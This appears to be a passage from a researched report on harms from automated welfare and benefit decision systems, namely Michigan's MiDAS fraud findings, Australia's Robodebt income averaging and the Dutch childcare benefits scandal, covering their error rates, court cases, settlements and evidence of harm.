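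Critics also still object to how the county adopted the tool. The county held six meetings, three for feedback from outside groups and funders and three to which it invited more than 30 organisations. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that the county counted these meetings as community engagement, although the outsiders named in its process evaluation were service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The evaluation does not list parents whom the county had investigated. The county spent $1.19 million developing and evaluating the first version. When other researchers held discussion groups with parents, social workers and lawyers, some participants said the money spent on the tool would have done more good if the county had given it to families.

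## Michigan: false fraud findings in unemployment insurance

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to accuse people of fraud. The system combined data matching with fixed rules and did not make predictions. Court files record almost to the dollar what the accusations cost some of these people, whereas nobody has measured what a high score in Allegheny County costs a family in wages, rent or debt.

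Unemployment insurance is not means-tested. Employer taxes fund it, and it goes to laid-off workers who have earned enough in the past. Many of the accused had found new jobs by the time the agency pursued them, so it could take their wages and tax refunds.

### From a quarterly wage to a fraud finding

MiDAS cost about $47 million and went live in October 2013, a year after the agency laid off 400 employees, a third of its workforce. A contractor had recommended automation partly because "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud". The fullest account of what followed is by Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). Bridge Magazine interviewed four of the people accused of fraud in early 2017.

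The process usually began with MiDAS comparing the weeks in which a person had claimed benefits with the wages her employer had reported for that quarter. If the employer had not said which weeks the wages were for, the software divided them equally among all 13, a shortcut that Australia's Robodebt scheme also used. Kevin Grifka, an electrician, earned $9,407.13 in early 2014 before his layoff and nothing for the rest of the quarter. Spread over 13 weeks, that comes to about $724 a week, so he seemed to have been working while he claimed benefits.

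MiDAS then issued a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen to go paperless got a generic email telling them to check their online accounts, with no mention of fraud. The rest got a letter at their last known address, and the agency kept writing to some addresses even after its mail there had been returned. The software also searched claims going back up to six years, so many people it flagged had long since stopped checking their accounts.

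The questionnaire asked claimants whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. One of the listed answers to the second question was "I needed the money". The software's rules treated anyone who chose it as guilty of fraud, even if they had just denied any intent to deceive. Anyone who did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 by post, was found guilty by default. Michigan law defines fraud as an intentional misstatement or omission that leads to an overpayment, but MiDAS could not judge intent. Indiana's system had also penalized people for not responding, but the penalty there was the loss of a benefit.

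A finding of fraud ended any current benefits and created an overpayment debt. For overpayments of $500 or more, the penalty was four times the overpayment, plus interest of 1 per cent a month. *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases* (Gerdes, 2016) gives the example of a $6,000 overpayment that became a debt of $30,000. According to the Michigan League for Public Policy, federal law required a penalty of only 15 per cent, which would have made the debt $6,900. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent her a demand for payment and then sent the tax authorities an order to hand over her refunds. If this did not clear the debt, the agency took part of her wages.

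In court records and Bridge Magazine's interviews, the amounts demanded from ten people range from about $7,000 to $84,000, and half are above $20,000. People with large debts are more likely to sue or talk to a reporter, so the typical demand was probably smaller. The highest reported demand was $187,000 (Gilman, 2020, *How algorithms intended to root out welfare fraud often punish the poor*).

Some people who missed the questionnaire could have been reached. Somebody opened Patti Jo Cahoo's online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding, and she admitted that she regularly deleted the agency's emails. Lawson still saw strong evidence that the procedures violated due process, because the questionnaires did not tell people what they had supposedly done.

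### What the 93 per cent covers

The most quoted figure about MiDAS, a 93 per cent error rate, comes from a 2016 review in which the agency re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 fraud findings and decided that 20,965 were not fraud (Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017)). The computer had decided all 22,427 cases by itself. Gilman and others have since applied the figure to every finding, but the share was lower once the agency had reviewed the rest. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results.

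| Findings reviewed | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer, 2016 batch | 22,427 | 93% |
| Decided by computer, final count | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then passed to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Whole review, final count | 62,784 | About 70% |

The whole review covered 49,910 people and excluded 4,955 findings that had already gone through appeals. The agency reversed about 44,000 findings, but some people had more than one. News reports usually say that the state wrongly accused 40,000 people. In May 2017, the agency used that number for everyone whose case it was reviewing, including people whose findings it upheld, so the number of people wrongly accused may be somewhat lower.

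In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat, so they could still owe it back. In others the averaged wages were wrong, or at least unproven. Among the cases with some staff involvement that the agency had reviewed by May 2017, averaging accounted for 72 per cent of reversals. The agency reversed findings based on averaging unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers would not (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017)). Reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on a failure to reply. The 93 per cent reversal rate therefore mostly measures how often the agency lacked adequate proof of fraud, not how many claimants had reported everything correctly. Even so, the agency should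 not have fined them without that proof.

The 44 per cent is in some ways more worrying, because an employee had handled those cases. Staff could make a determination, but they followed the same decision trees as the software. It is also unclear how much any employee did in a given case. The agency once estimated that the computer alone had decided 14.8 per cent of findings, but its final review put the share at 64 per cent.

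Fraud findings had been rising before MiDAS. Bridge Magazine reports 2,822 in 2009, 10,535 in 2012, and 23,385 in 2014, the system's first full year. Automation let Michigan more than double the 2012 number with fewer staff.

### Nancy DeRocco's debt

Nancy DeRocco worked for a credit card processing company and lived in Sterling Heights, near Detroit. The agency decided it had overpaid her about $3,000 in 2012, and penalties and interest raised the debt to more than $14,000. She told Bridge Magazine that she learned of the debt only when the state seized her tax refunds, worth over $2,000.

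In the summer of 2015 the agency began taking a quarter of her pay. She applied for a hardship waiver, but the agency replied that it could not waive a debt arising from fraud. She filed for bankruptcy that October. The following February the court cut the remaining $11,933.57 debt to just over $3,300, to be paid at $200 a month. By early 2017 she had lost $5,420, well over the original sum, and her lawyer still could not work out what had led to the fraud finding.

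Each step in DeRocco's case led to the next, and agency documents support the main figures. She said she was "barely making it" before the garnishment, so some other setback might have bankrupted her eventually. She did not describe what happened to her credit record, but a bankruptcy generally makes it harder to borrow or buy a home. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Jobless Errors Forced Hundreds of Bankruptcies* mentions this harm in its summary of the Michigan cases.

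The label "fraud" caused much of the harm because it blocked the usual ways out of debt. Bankruptcy cancels most debts, but not always those arising from fraud. When accused claimants filed for bankruptcy, the agency often sued to preserve the debt, arguing that its own fraud finding was final. Gerdes cites judges who rejected this argument because the claimant had never had a hearing.

Others settled, including Kristen Mendyk. The agency took $5,983.71 from her wages and tax refund between 2014 and 2016, after sending its questionnaires to an address where she said she no longer lived. In October 2016 it reconsidered her case, but its letter came back undelivered. She filed for bankruptcy that December, and in April 2017 she signed a judgment admitting fraud and agreeing to pay another $6,793.70.

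Correcting an error also cost money. Michigan Public (2015) reported that a claimant named Patterson paid a lawyer $2,000 he had set aside for taxes, then won his appeal. Robert Nevins, who operates heavy equipment for the city of Lansing, paid $2,000 in legal fees to recover $6,000. His two-week paycheck had dropped from $1,000 to about $650, and he fell behind on his bills. He said working overtime helped less than it should have because the state took more whenever he earned more.

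A fraud finding could also reduce the benefits paid on a later claim. A judge cleared Felicia Christian of a 2015 fraud accusation, but the state still withheld part of her federal unemployment benefits during the pandemic to repay the supposed debt (BridgeDetroit).

### How many went bankrupt

These cases show how a false finding could lead to insolvency, but not how often it did. The best available count, which a statement from Michigan House Democrats attributes to the agency, is 1,100 bankruptcies among the falsely accused, or less than 3 per cent of 40,000 people. The count includes anyone who would have gone bankrupt anyway after losing a job, and leaves out anyone who lost a home or a car without filing for bankruptcy. The Michigan League for Public Policy and Gilman also list homelessness and suicide among the consequences, but neither gives numbers.

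No systematic study of bankruptcies or later earnings among the accused appears to exist. MiDAS averaged wages only when an employer had not reported them by week, so a researcher could study these outcomes by comparing claimants whose employers gave weekly figures with similar claimants whose employers did not.

Only 13 per cent of the staff-handled findings that the agency had reversed by May 2017 led to a refund. In many of the other cases, there was nothing to refund because the agency had not collected any of the penalty. Refunds from the whole review totalled more than $20.8 million, an average of about $470 for each reversed finding. Since most people in that early group were owed nothing, the losses must have fallen heavily on a minority. A debt could also do harm before anyone paid it. Fox 2 Detroit's *Michigan residents wrongly accused of unemployment fraud by glitch* reported that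 some of the accused failed background checks for jobs and that 350 people pleaded guilty to fraud they had not committed.

### Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency

In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested on time through its website, but the agency seized his tax refund in June 2015. He sued on 9 September 2015. Three weeks later the agency declared its findings "null and void", and it then returned his money.

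His class action lasted much longer. The state argued that the claims were too late, and in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the six-month limit ran from when the state first took a person's property. This preserved Bauserman's claim but excluded people whose property the state had first taken earlier. The state also argued that people could not sue it for damages for violating the Michigan constitution. The court rejected that argument by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), because people who had lost property without due process had no other adequate remedy.

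Three months later, the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. About 3,200 people shared the money, an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. The claimants' lawyer, Michael Pitt, told Bridge Michigan (2024) that everyone would get back more than they had lost, with substantial extra payments for those who had suffered a "traumatic life event". The first payments were due more than eight years after Bauserman sued and about nine years after the agency accused him. The great majority of the wrongly accused were not in the class, so they had received refunds at most.

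### Fraud decisions since 2015

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, four months after another group of claimants sued in federal court. The director at the time later testified that staff had warned her the system was finding fraud too often. In September, an official at the US Department of Labor told her that fraud determinations "may not be made by an automated system" (*Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan). The director disputed this reading of the rules, but in November the Department of Labor formally found that the practice had broken federal law.

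The agency said in 2017 that, since then, only trained staff had decided whether a claimant committed fraud. A settlement of the federal case that year made the change binding and stopped the agency from averaging wages. The agency kept MiDAS for other work, and in 2022 it announced a $78 million replacement, due in 2025.

Collecting before settling disputes led to another class action. During the pandemic, the agency had ordered workers to repay benefits before deciding whether their protests or appeals were on time (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024)). The state settled the case for $55 million. The settlement covers more than 23,000 workers, and when a judge approved it in May 2025, he also ended a pause on collecting certain overpayments from claims filed since March 2020 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance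 Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic era lawsuit* (2025)).

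## Australia: Robodebt and debts from averaged income

Between July 2015 and November 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government used averaged wages to claim that hundreds of thousands of people had been overpaid benefits and had to repay them. Like Michigan's system, Robodebt matched data and applied fixed rules rather than making predictions. But it was far larger, and the people told to repay money had received means-tested benefits, such as Newstart for unemployed adults and Youth Allowance for students and young jobseekers.

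### A year's wages divided by 26

Under Australian law, a person's earnings in a fortnight affect her benefit for that fortnight, so recipients had to report their earnings every two weeks. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) explains that the entitlement of someone with irregular work could therefore change from one fortnight to the next. Employers reported wages to the tax office annually and could give the period of employment as the whole financial year, even if the job had lasted three months.

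Robodebt's software compared the two records. If they differed and the recipient did not explain why, it divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had reported, or among all 26 if that period was the whole year. It then recalculated the recipient's benefit as though they had earned the average every fortnight, and treated anything they had been paid above the new amount as a debt.

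Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefit with no earnings, all of which she reports correctly. Her income for the year is A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average. Under simplified rules, a recipient can earn A$100 a fortnight without penalty and loses 50 cents of benefit for every further dollar. The software would conclude that the agency had overpaid her by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 in each benefit fortnight:

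false debt = 13 × A$450 = A$5,850

She owes nothing. The 10 per cent penalty that the government added to many debts would raise the demand to A$6,435.

If she had instead earned A$1,000 every fortnight, the average would have matched her real income and created no false debt. The error therefore affects people with irregular earnings, such as casual workers and anyone who loses a job partway through the year. Unemployment benefits exist largely for these people. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness on the scheme, points out in Austaxpolicy that students are also at risk because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Pay from a full-time summer job could look like income earned during term.

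### Leaving the claimant to disprove it

A royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, investigated the scheme in 2022 and 2023. The overview of its report, in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how the Department of Human Services handled such discrepancies before Robodebt. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained unresolved, required the employer to give more specific payment details. Officers averaged a recipient's income only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. Under Robodebt, the department treated the tax office's figure as sufficient proof of a debt unless the recipient could show otherwise.

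That was hard to do. Reviews went back about five years, while the department's website had said people needed to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business or would not help, and some recipients did not want a former boss to know they had been on benefits. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would use the website, which had trouble accepting documents and sometimes went down.

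Many people never reached the website because the department had written to an old address or to an online account they no longer checked. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. According to a passage of the commission's report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the pilot implied that 60 per cent of the planned reviews would produce debts that were "probably inaccurate". The 60 per cent figure was a forecast of how often the department would rely on averages, not a count of debts found to be wrong.

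Replying could also create a debt. The letter asked people to confirm their employer's name and their earnings for the stated period. Many confirmed the total because it was correct for the year, and nobody warned them that the software would then average it. The policy scholar Moynihan describes a similar problem on the website in *Robodebt*. A long page of legal text ended with a statement that anyone who clicked "Next" admitted the overpayment and agreed to repay it, and many people clicked without reading that far.

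The penalty, though far smaller than Michigan's, had no better basis than the debts. It legally required proof that a recipient had failed to report a change in income, but the department's lawyers seem to have assumed this of anyone with an averaged debt.

### What the government demanded and collected

Murphy found that the government claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people in debts calculated from averaged income, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. On average, it demanded roughly A$4,100 per person and took nearly A$2,000 from each person who paid. Bill Shorten, speaking as a minister in the next government, gave a higher figure of 526,000 people in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*. The class action against the government covered about 648,000 people, but it included some whose debts the department had worked out from their own payslips.

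These sums measure debts that had no legal basis, but some of the people charged may still have been overpaid. The government argued that four of the lead claimants in the class action had been. For some other people, officials recalculated the debt from payslips or bank statements and got a figure at least as high as the amount already collected. In 2020 the government decided to refund or cancel every averaged debt, so the size of the refunds doesn't show how much recipients had owed.

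If a person who owed a debt was still on benefits, the department began deducting money from her payments automatically unless she agreed to a repayment plan within 28 days. It could take a former recipient's tax refund, savings or wages by sending a garnishee notice, an order to a third party to hand over a debtor's money. It sent these notices to the tax office and banks throughout the scheme, and software generated the vast majority of them, according to the extracts published by Self Employed Australia. The government could also ban debtors from leaving the country, and people told the commission how the threat had affected them.

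Private firms pursued former recipients who did not respond. The New Daily (2023) reported that three of them earned A$11.6 million for chasing nearly 300,000 debts. The debts were worth A$955 million, but the firms recovered only A$97 million. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt*, a Senate committee heard that some firms made repeated threatening phone calls and said they would seize people's assets or garnish their wages, which they had no power to do. Officials had told senators in 2017 that they did not send a debt to collectors if they knew the person was vulnerable, the Parliament of Australia records. But the markers that identified vulnerable people in the department's files often lapsed, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

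The scheme was supposed to save A$4.7 billion but saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, the news agency AAP reported, citing the commission's findings. With later compensation, the cost to the government has passed A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily (2026).

### Evidence of harm

The best-documented harm is the loss of money. Government records show that 381,000 people paid, and refunds began only in July 2020, so some people went without the money for years. The records do not show how people raised the money. Moynihan writes that some took out loans, reached their credit card limits or sold their cars. A worker who sold her car to pay a false debt could later lose her job as a result, but he does not report whether this happened to anyone.

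Evidence of the wider effects comes largely from testimony. Before Murphy approved the first settlement of the class action, 680 people filed objections to it. Many described financial hardship and serious anxiety, and some said they had thought about suicide. One mother told the court that her son had killed himself after the government demanded money that she says he did not owe. Others wrote of their shame at being called welfare cheats. Ministers had encouraged the impression that people with debts were cheats. Alan Tudge, then the human services minister, warned on television that they "may end up in prison", although the royal commission heard evidence that welfare fraud was minuscule.

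These statements are good evidence that some people suffered badly, but not of how many did, because the objectors made up only about 0.1 per cent of the class and had chosen to write. People who had been seriously harmed had more reason than others to object, though some may have been too ill or ashamed to do so. Murphy was judging only whether the settlement was fair, so he did not have to decide whether a debt had caused any particular illness or death.

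The royal commission also heard from bereaved mothers, and found that a number of people had died by suicide after the government claimed debts from them. After a death, the department sometimes reviewed the individual case but not the scheme. Letters, medical records and relatives' accounts can provide strong evidence that a debt contributed to a particular death, but they cannot show whether Robodebt raised the suicide rate. Among more than 400,000 people over four years, some would have died by suicide without the scheme, and people on benefits are often already ill or short of money. Measuring the scheme's effect would require a comparison with similar recipients who had discrepancies in their records but whom the department had not yet contacted. The same comparison could test for effects on hospital visits, earnings or other debts.

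In *Accountability and justice* (2022), a Senate committee concluded that the scheme had undermined many people's financial security and their willingness to deal with government services. This reluctance could deepen poverty long after the refunds, because someone who fears another demand for repayment may not claim benefits when she next loses a job, and so go without income she is entitled to.

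### Early warnings and the first settlement

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might conflict with the fortnightly income test. A memo to ministers in February 2015 said that the plan would need new legislation. A few weeks later, officials drafted a cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and said that the method of calculating payments would not change. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) quotes the royal commission's finding that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently reversed.

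By the end of May 2017, the tribunal that hears benefit appeals had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions. The government did not appeal to a court, which could have settled the question for everyone. It went on averaging other people's incomes, so each successful appeal helped only the person who had brought it.

The class action began on 19 November 2019. Eight days later, in a separate test case, *Amato*, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was invalid. It stopped raising debts based on averages alone that month. It announced refunds in May 2020 and apologised in June, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA.

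The two sides settled the class action that November, on the day the trial was due to start, and Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. News reports often put the settlement at A$1.2 billion, apparently because they include refunds and cancelled debts. The new money came to A$112 million, including legal costs. The government was already returning what it had taken, so the A$112 million mainly compensated people for the time they had spent without their money. More than half of recipients got less than A$300 and a quarter got less than A$50, according to Field, in *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

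Murphy called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" but found little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. He said a blunder is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

### The royal commission and the second settlement

The royal commission revealed thousands of documents that Murphy had never seen. In its July 2023 report, it described dishonesty and collusion to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

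The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Several address how a disputed decision can lead to a seized tax refund. The commission recommended that, where the law allows, the agency not collect a debt while someone is disputing it, and that it take hardship into account. It also recommended that the government restore a six-year limit on court action to recover old debts, publish the rules used in automated decisions so that outside experts can check them, and consider giving an independent body the power to audit those decisions.

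Two members of the class used the new documents to try to reopen the 2021 settlement. They argued misfeasance in public office, here meaning that officials knew the scheme was unlawful, or didn't care whether it was, and were at least reckless about the harm. The parties reached a new agreement in 2025, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the first settlement. Up to A$475 million of this is for compensation, less A$35 million for the company that funded the litigation.

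People who paid money towards a debt can receive A$1,750 without proving any further loss if the debt rested wholly on averages or they had paid more than they turned out to owe. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the averaged debt harmed them. Claimants can ask for an individual assessment instead of a fixed sum, with up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. People who were close to someone who died can also claim if the debt materially contributed to the death and they developed a psychiatric illness as a result.

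The second settlement imposes an administrative burden that the first did not. About 394,000 people qualified for a share of the first without registering, but only about 116,000 had registered for the second by the time of Beach's judgment. One objector had warned that vulnerable people would not realise they needed to register. Another pointed out that people in severe hardship often couldn't afford the medical care that would now prove their illness. Any compensation left over goes back to the government. The individual assessments, due to finish by July 2028, could provide a much fuller record of people's losses, though only for those who registered and could document their losses.

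The royal commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). NACC first declined to investigate them, but its inspector found that decision flawed because the commissioner had a conflict of interest, as Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains. In findings published on 11 March, NACC (2026) concluded that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers who were preparing the 2015 cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. NACC cleared the other four. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions to its investigators could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

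### How much to blame on the software

One can reasonably object that Robodebt was an unlawful policy that software only enlarged. Dividing a year's wages by 26 can be done on a pocket calculator. Ministers wanted savings, and officials hid the legal problem from cabinet. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version, in which employees handled the cases but still relied on tax office figures to raise debts against people who didn't respond. If parliament had changed the law to permit averaging, the same program would have lawfully raised debts for overpayments that people had never received.

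Automation contributed more than the objection suggests, although the objection is right about where the scheme came from. The plan was to review 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, about 289,000 for each year, compared with 20,000 under the old system. Having staff contact every employer would have used up much of the expected savings, so the scheme depended on removing staff from the process. That also left fewer officers checking files who might notice that a debt made no sense.

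The software itself caused some of the errors. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some wages twice when an employer's name appeared in slightly different forms. A whistleblower at the department said staff were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence a recipient had already supplied. The department later introduced a manual check, which the commission took as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

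Fixing these faults would have corrected some debts, but the software would still have charged the woman in the example A$5,850 even if it had worked perfectly. Having an agency employee approve each debt would not have been enough either, as the manual version of 2015 shows. The employee would also have needed the time and authority to find out from the recipient's employer when the recipient had actually worked.

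## The Netherlands: childcare benefit and full repayment

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority often demanded a whole year's benefit back because parents had made a small mistake, whereas Robodebt charged many Australians for overpayments that had never happened. Between about 2004 and 2019, the Dutch authority wrongly stopped or reclaimed the benefit of tens of thousands of families, and it treated many of them as fraudsters. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. The size of the debts came from a repayment rule that predated the authority's risk score and did not depend on it. The score took nationality into account, and people abroad know the scandal mainly as a case of a discriminatory algorithm.

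### How a small fault became a year's debt

Parents in the Netherlands who use registered childcare can claim a benefit towards its cost. About 583,000 households received it when Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, investigated the system in 2020. Both poor and middle-income families receive the benefit, but it covers a larger share of the bill for families with low incomes. Parents must work, study or be in a programme that leads to work, and they must pay part of the bill themselves.

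The tax authority pays the benefit in advance, based on what the parent expects to earn and how much care she expects to use. After the year ends, it works out the correct amount and pays or reclaims the difference. A parent who gets a pay rise and forgets to report it will therefore owe money even if nobody suspects her of wrongdoing.

A small mistake should lead to a small debt under such a system, but the authority followed what Dutch officials later called an "all-or-nothing" approach. If it found a fault, such as a missing signature or a parent's failure to pay her full share, it reclaimed the benefit for the whole year, according to *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022), a study by the national statistics office, CBS. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

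Suppose a year's childcare costs €15,000 and the benefit covers 90 per cent. The parent receives €13,500 and must pay the remaining €1,500 herself, but manages to pay only €1,000. The nursery has received €14,500, and 90 per cent of that is €13,050.

proportionate debt = 13,500 − 13,050 = €450

all-or-nothing debt = €13,500

She owes 30 times as much under the second rule, and she has already spent the money on the nursery. A better-off family whose benefit covered 40 per cent of the same bill would owe €6,000, so the rule was also harsher on poorer families.

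Debts grew very large when the authority went back several years. In 2012 it demanded that Chermaine Leysner, a student with three children under six, repay all the benefit she had received since 2008, which came to over €100,000, according to a news article in the AI Incident Database. Leysner said the affair took nine years of her life. The debt and her mother's cancer led to depression and burnout. She also separated from the children's father, and one of her sons sometimes went to school with a hole in his shoe.

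Parents who could not pay at once could normally ask for a repayment plan based on what they could afford, but the authority refused this to anyone it had labelled as acting with "intent or gross negligence". The label closed off the usual ways out of debt, much as the word "fraud" did in Michigan.

### The risk classification model

The tax authority introduced its risk classification model in 2013. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model scored applications for childcare benefit by their risk of being inaccurate. It was trained on past applications that staff had found correct or incorrect, and gave higher scores to new applications that resembled the incorrect ones. Amnesty calls the model self-learning because it could adjust itself as it received new results. An application can be inaccurate without being dishonest, so the score at best measured the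 likelihood of mistakes.

One input to the model was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2022 the government acknowledged that another input, how long the applicant had had a citizen service number, also brought nationality into the model. People born in the Netherlands generally get a number at birth, while immigrants get one when they register, so this input can partly reveal where someone comes from. In 2021 Dutch news media reported that a low income also raised the score.

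The authority passed the applications with the highest scores to employees, who checked them by hand. According to Amnesty, the employees did not learn why the model had scored an application highly. After the check, the authority paid either the original amount or an adjusted one. If the check found a missing signature, the family could lose the year's benefit under the all-or-nothing rule, even though a high score by itself was not an accusation of fraud and did not create a debt.

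The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded in July 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory, and that the authority did not need nationality data because less intrusive methods were available. The tax authority shut the model down that month but did not approve an assessment of its privacy risks until March 2021. The regulator fined the tax authority in December 2021. These findings concern the legality of the data processing, so they do not show how many parents lost money because of a score.

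Amnesty International's press release *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) makes the broader claim that profiling built into the system led the authority to falsely accuse tens of thousands of parents. The evidence better supports the description in Amnesty's questions and answers on the same research, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), which call the model a small but important part of the scandal.

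### Separating the score from the rules

The authority harmed families through at least four practices, and only one of them involved prediction.

| Practice | What it determined | Direct effect on the family |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Which applications an employee checked | A check, and possibly a lower payment |
| Group investigation | Whether the authority suspected everyone connected to a childcare agency | Intensive checks, and often an end to payments |
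| All-or-nothing rule | How much a parent owed after a fault | A debt for the whole year |
| "Intent or gross negligence" label | Whether she could get an affordable repayment plan | Collection regardless of her means |

A special team carried out the group investigations, looking for organised fraud by "facilitators", such as childcare agencies that helped parents make false claims. The authority worked on an "80/20" assumption that about 80 per cent of the parents in a suspected group were cheating and 20 per cent were innocent. In 2014 it stopped the benefits of more than 200 parents who used one childminding agency, and the National Ombudsman criticised this three years later. Using the agency was enough to put those parents under suspicion, so no model had to score them individually. However, the authority sometimes added risk scores to its information on suspected facilitators, so group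 investigations and risk scoring were not completely separate.

The all-or-nothing approach could ruin a family without a score, since it was in use years before the model. Leysner, whose story appears in an article about the dangers of algorithms, received her demand the year before the authority introduced the model. For families reviewed later, the score may well have determined whether an employee looked at their file. Choosing files by lottery would have spread these checks more fairly, but each family with a fault would still have owed just as much. A proportionate rule would have reduced the debt in the example by 97 per cent, however the authority had chosen the file.

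This does not mean that discrimination was a minor part of the scandal. CBS found that 29 per cent of victims had been born in the Netherlands to Dutch-born parents, compared with 78 per cent of other parents who claimed the benefit. Victims were also poorer. Before the authority's first wrongful correction, 44 per cent had household incomes in the lowest fifth nationally, compared with 11 per cent of the other parents. But income accounts for only part of the difference by origin. Among parents with similar incomes, education and households, the odds of becoming a victim were 8.9 times as high for those of Turkish origin as for those of Dutch origin, 7.5 times as high for those of Surinamese origin, 6.0 for those from the Dutch Caribbean and 5.8 for those of Moroccan origin.

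The model's nationality input cannot fully explain this pattern. People from the Dutch Caribbean are generally Dutch citizens, so an input that recorded only whether someone was Dutch would not have raised their scores. The input based on citizen service numbers could have contributed to the pattern, as could investigations of agencies that served particular communities. CBS's figures group together everyone harmed by any of the four practices.

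Two parliamentary inquiries mostly blamed policy. In November 2020 one committee questioned officials and ministers under oath, and it said in its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee criticised the group investigations and the failure to allow for individual circumstances. It also blamed parliament for passing a law without room for leniency, and the administrative courts for upholding the harsh reading of that law for so long.

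The second inquiry, which reported in February 2024, covered fraud policy and public services more widely. The committee wrote that the state had been "blind to people" (Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024)). In a long chapter of its report to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the committee found that members had themselves pushed for a hard line on fraud, neglected their duty as lawmakers and been slow to hold ministers to account. It also found that the business cases for anti-fraud work created perverse incentives. If a ministry has already budgeted for the money it expects to recover, leniency leaves a shortfall. The savings that Australian ministers expected from Robodebt created similar pressure.

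### Whether more children went into care

The most disputed claim about the scandal is that it caused the authorities to take children from their parents. CBS counted 1,675 victims' children whom the authorities had placed outside the home between 2015 and 2021, and 555 of them were still away in 2022. The 1,675 children made up just under 3 per cent of the victims' nearly 60,000 children, GGZ Totaal's *Toeslagenaffaire 1675 uithuisgeplaatste kinderen 555 zijn nog steeds niet thuis* reported. The count did not show how many of them would have gone into care anyway, so the justice inspectorate asked CBS to compare victims with similar families.

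CBS had a list of more than 25,000 recognised victims. It could use only those whose files the recovery organisation had examined in full, because only they had a date for the first wrongful correction, and only those with a date between 2012 and 2018, because of the years its child protection data covered. That left just under 5,000. It then estimated, for each family that claimed childcare benefit, the chance of becoming a victim:

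propensity score = P(victim | origin, income, household type, education, earlier arrears, …)

CBS paired each victim with the non-victim whose score was closest, among families of the same origin with the same number of children in the same year. After this matching, the two groups did not differ significantly on any characteristic in the model. CBS then counted how many households had a child protection order, in which a court either puts a family under supervision or transfers custody to a guardian.

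| Households with a child protection order | Victims | Matched families | All other benefit claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the year before the wrongful correction | About 3% | About 3% | Under 1% |
| At any time in the three years after it | About 4% | About 4% | About 1% |

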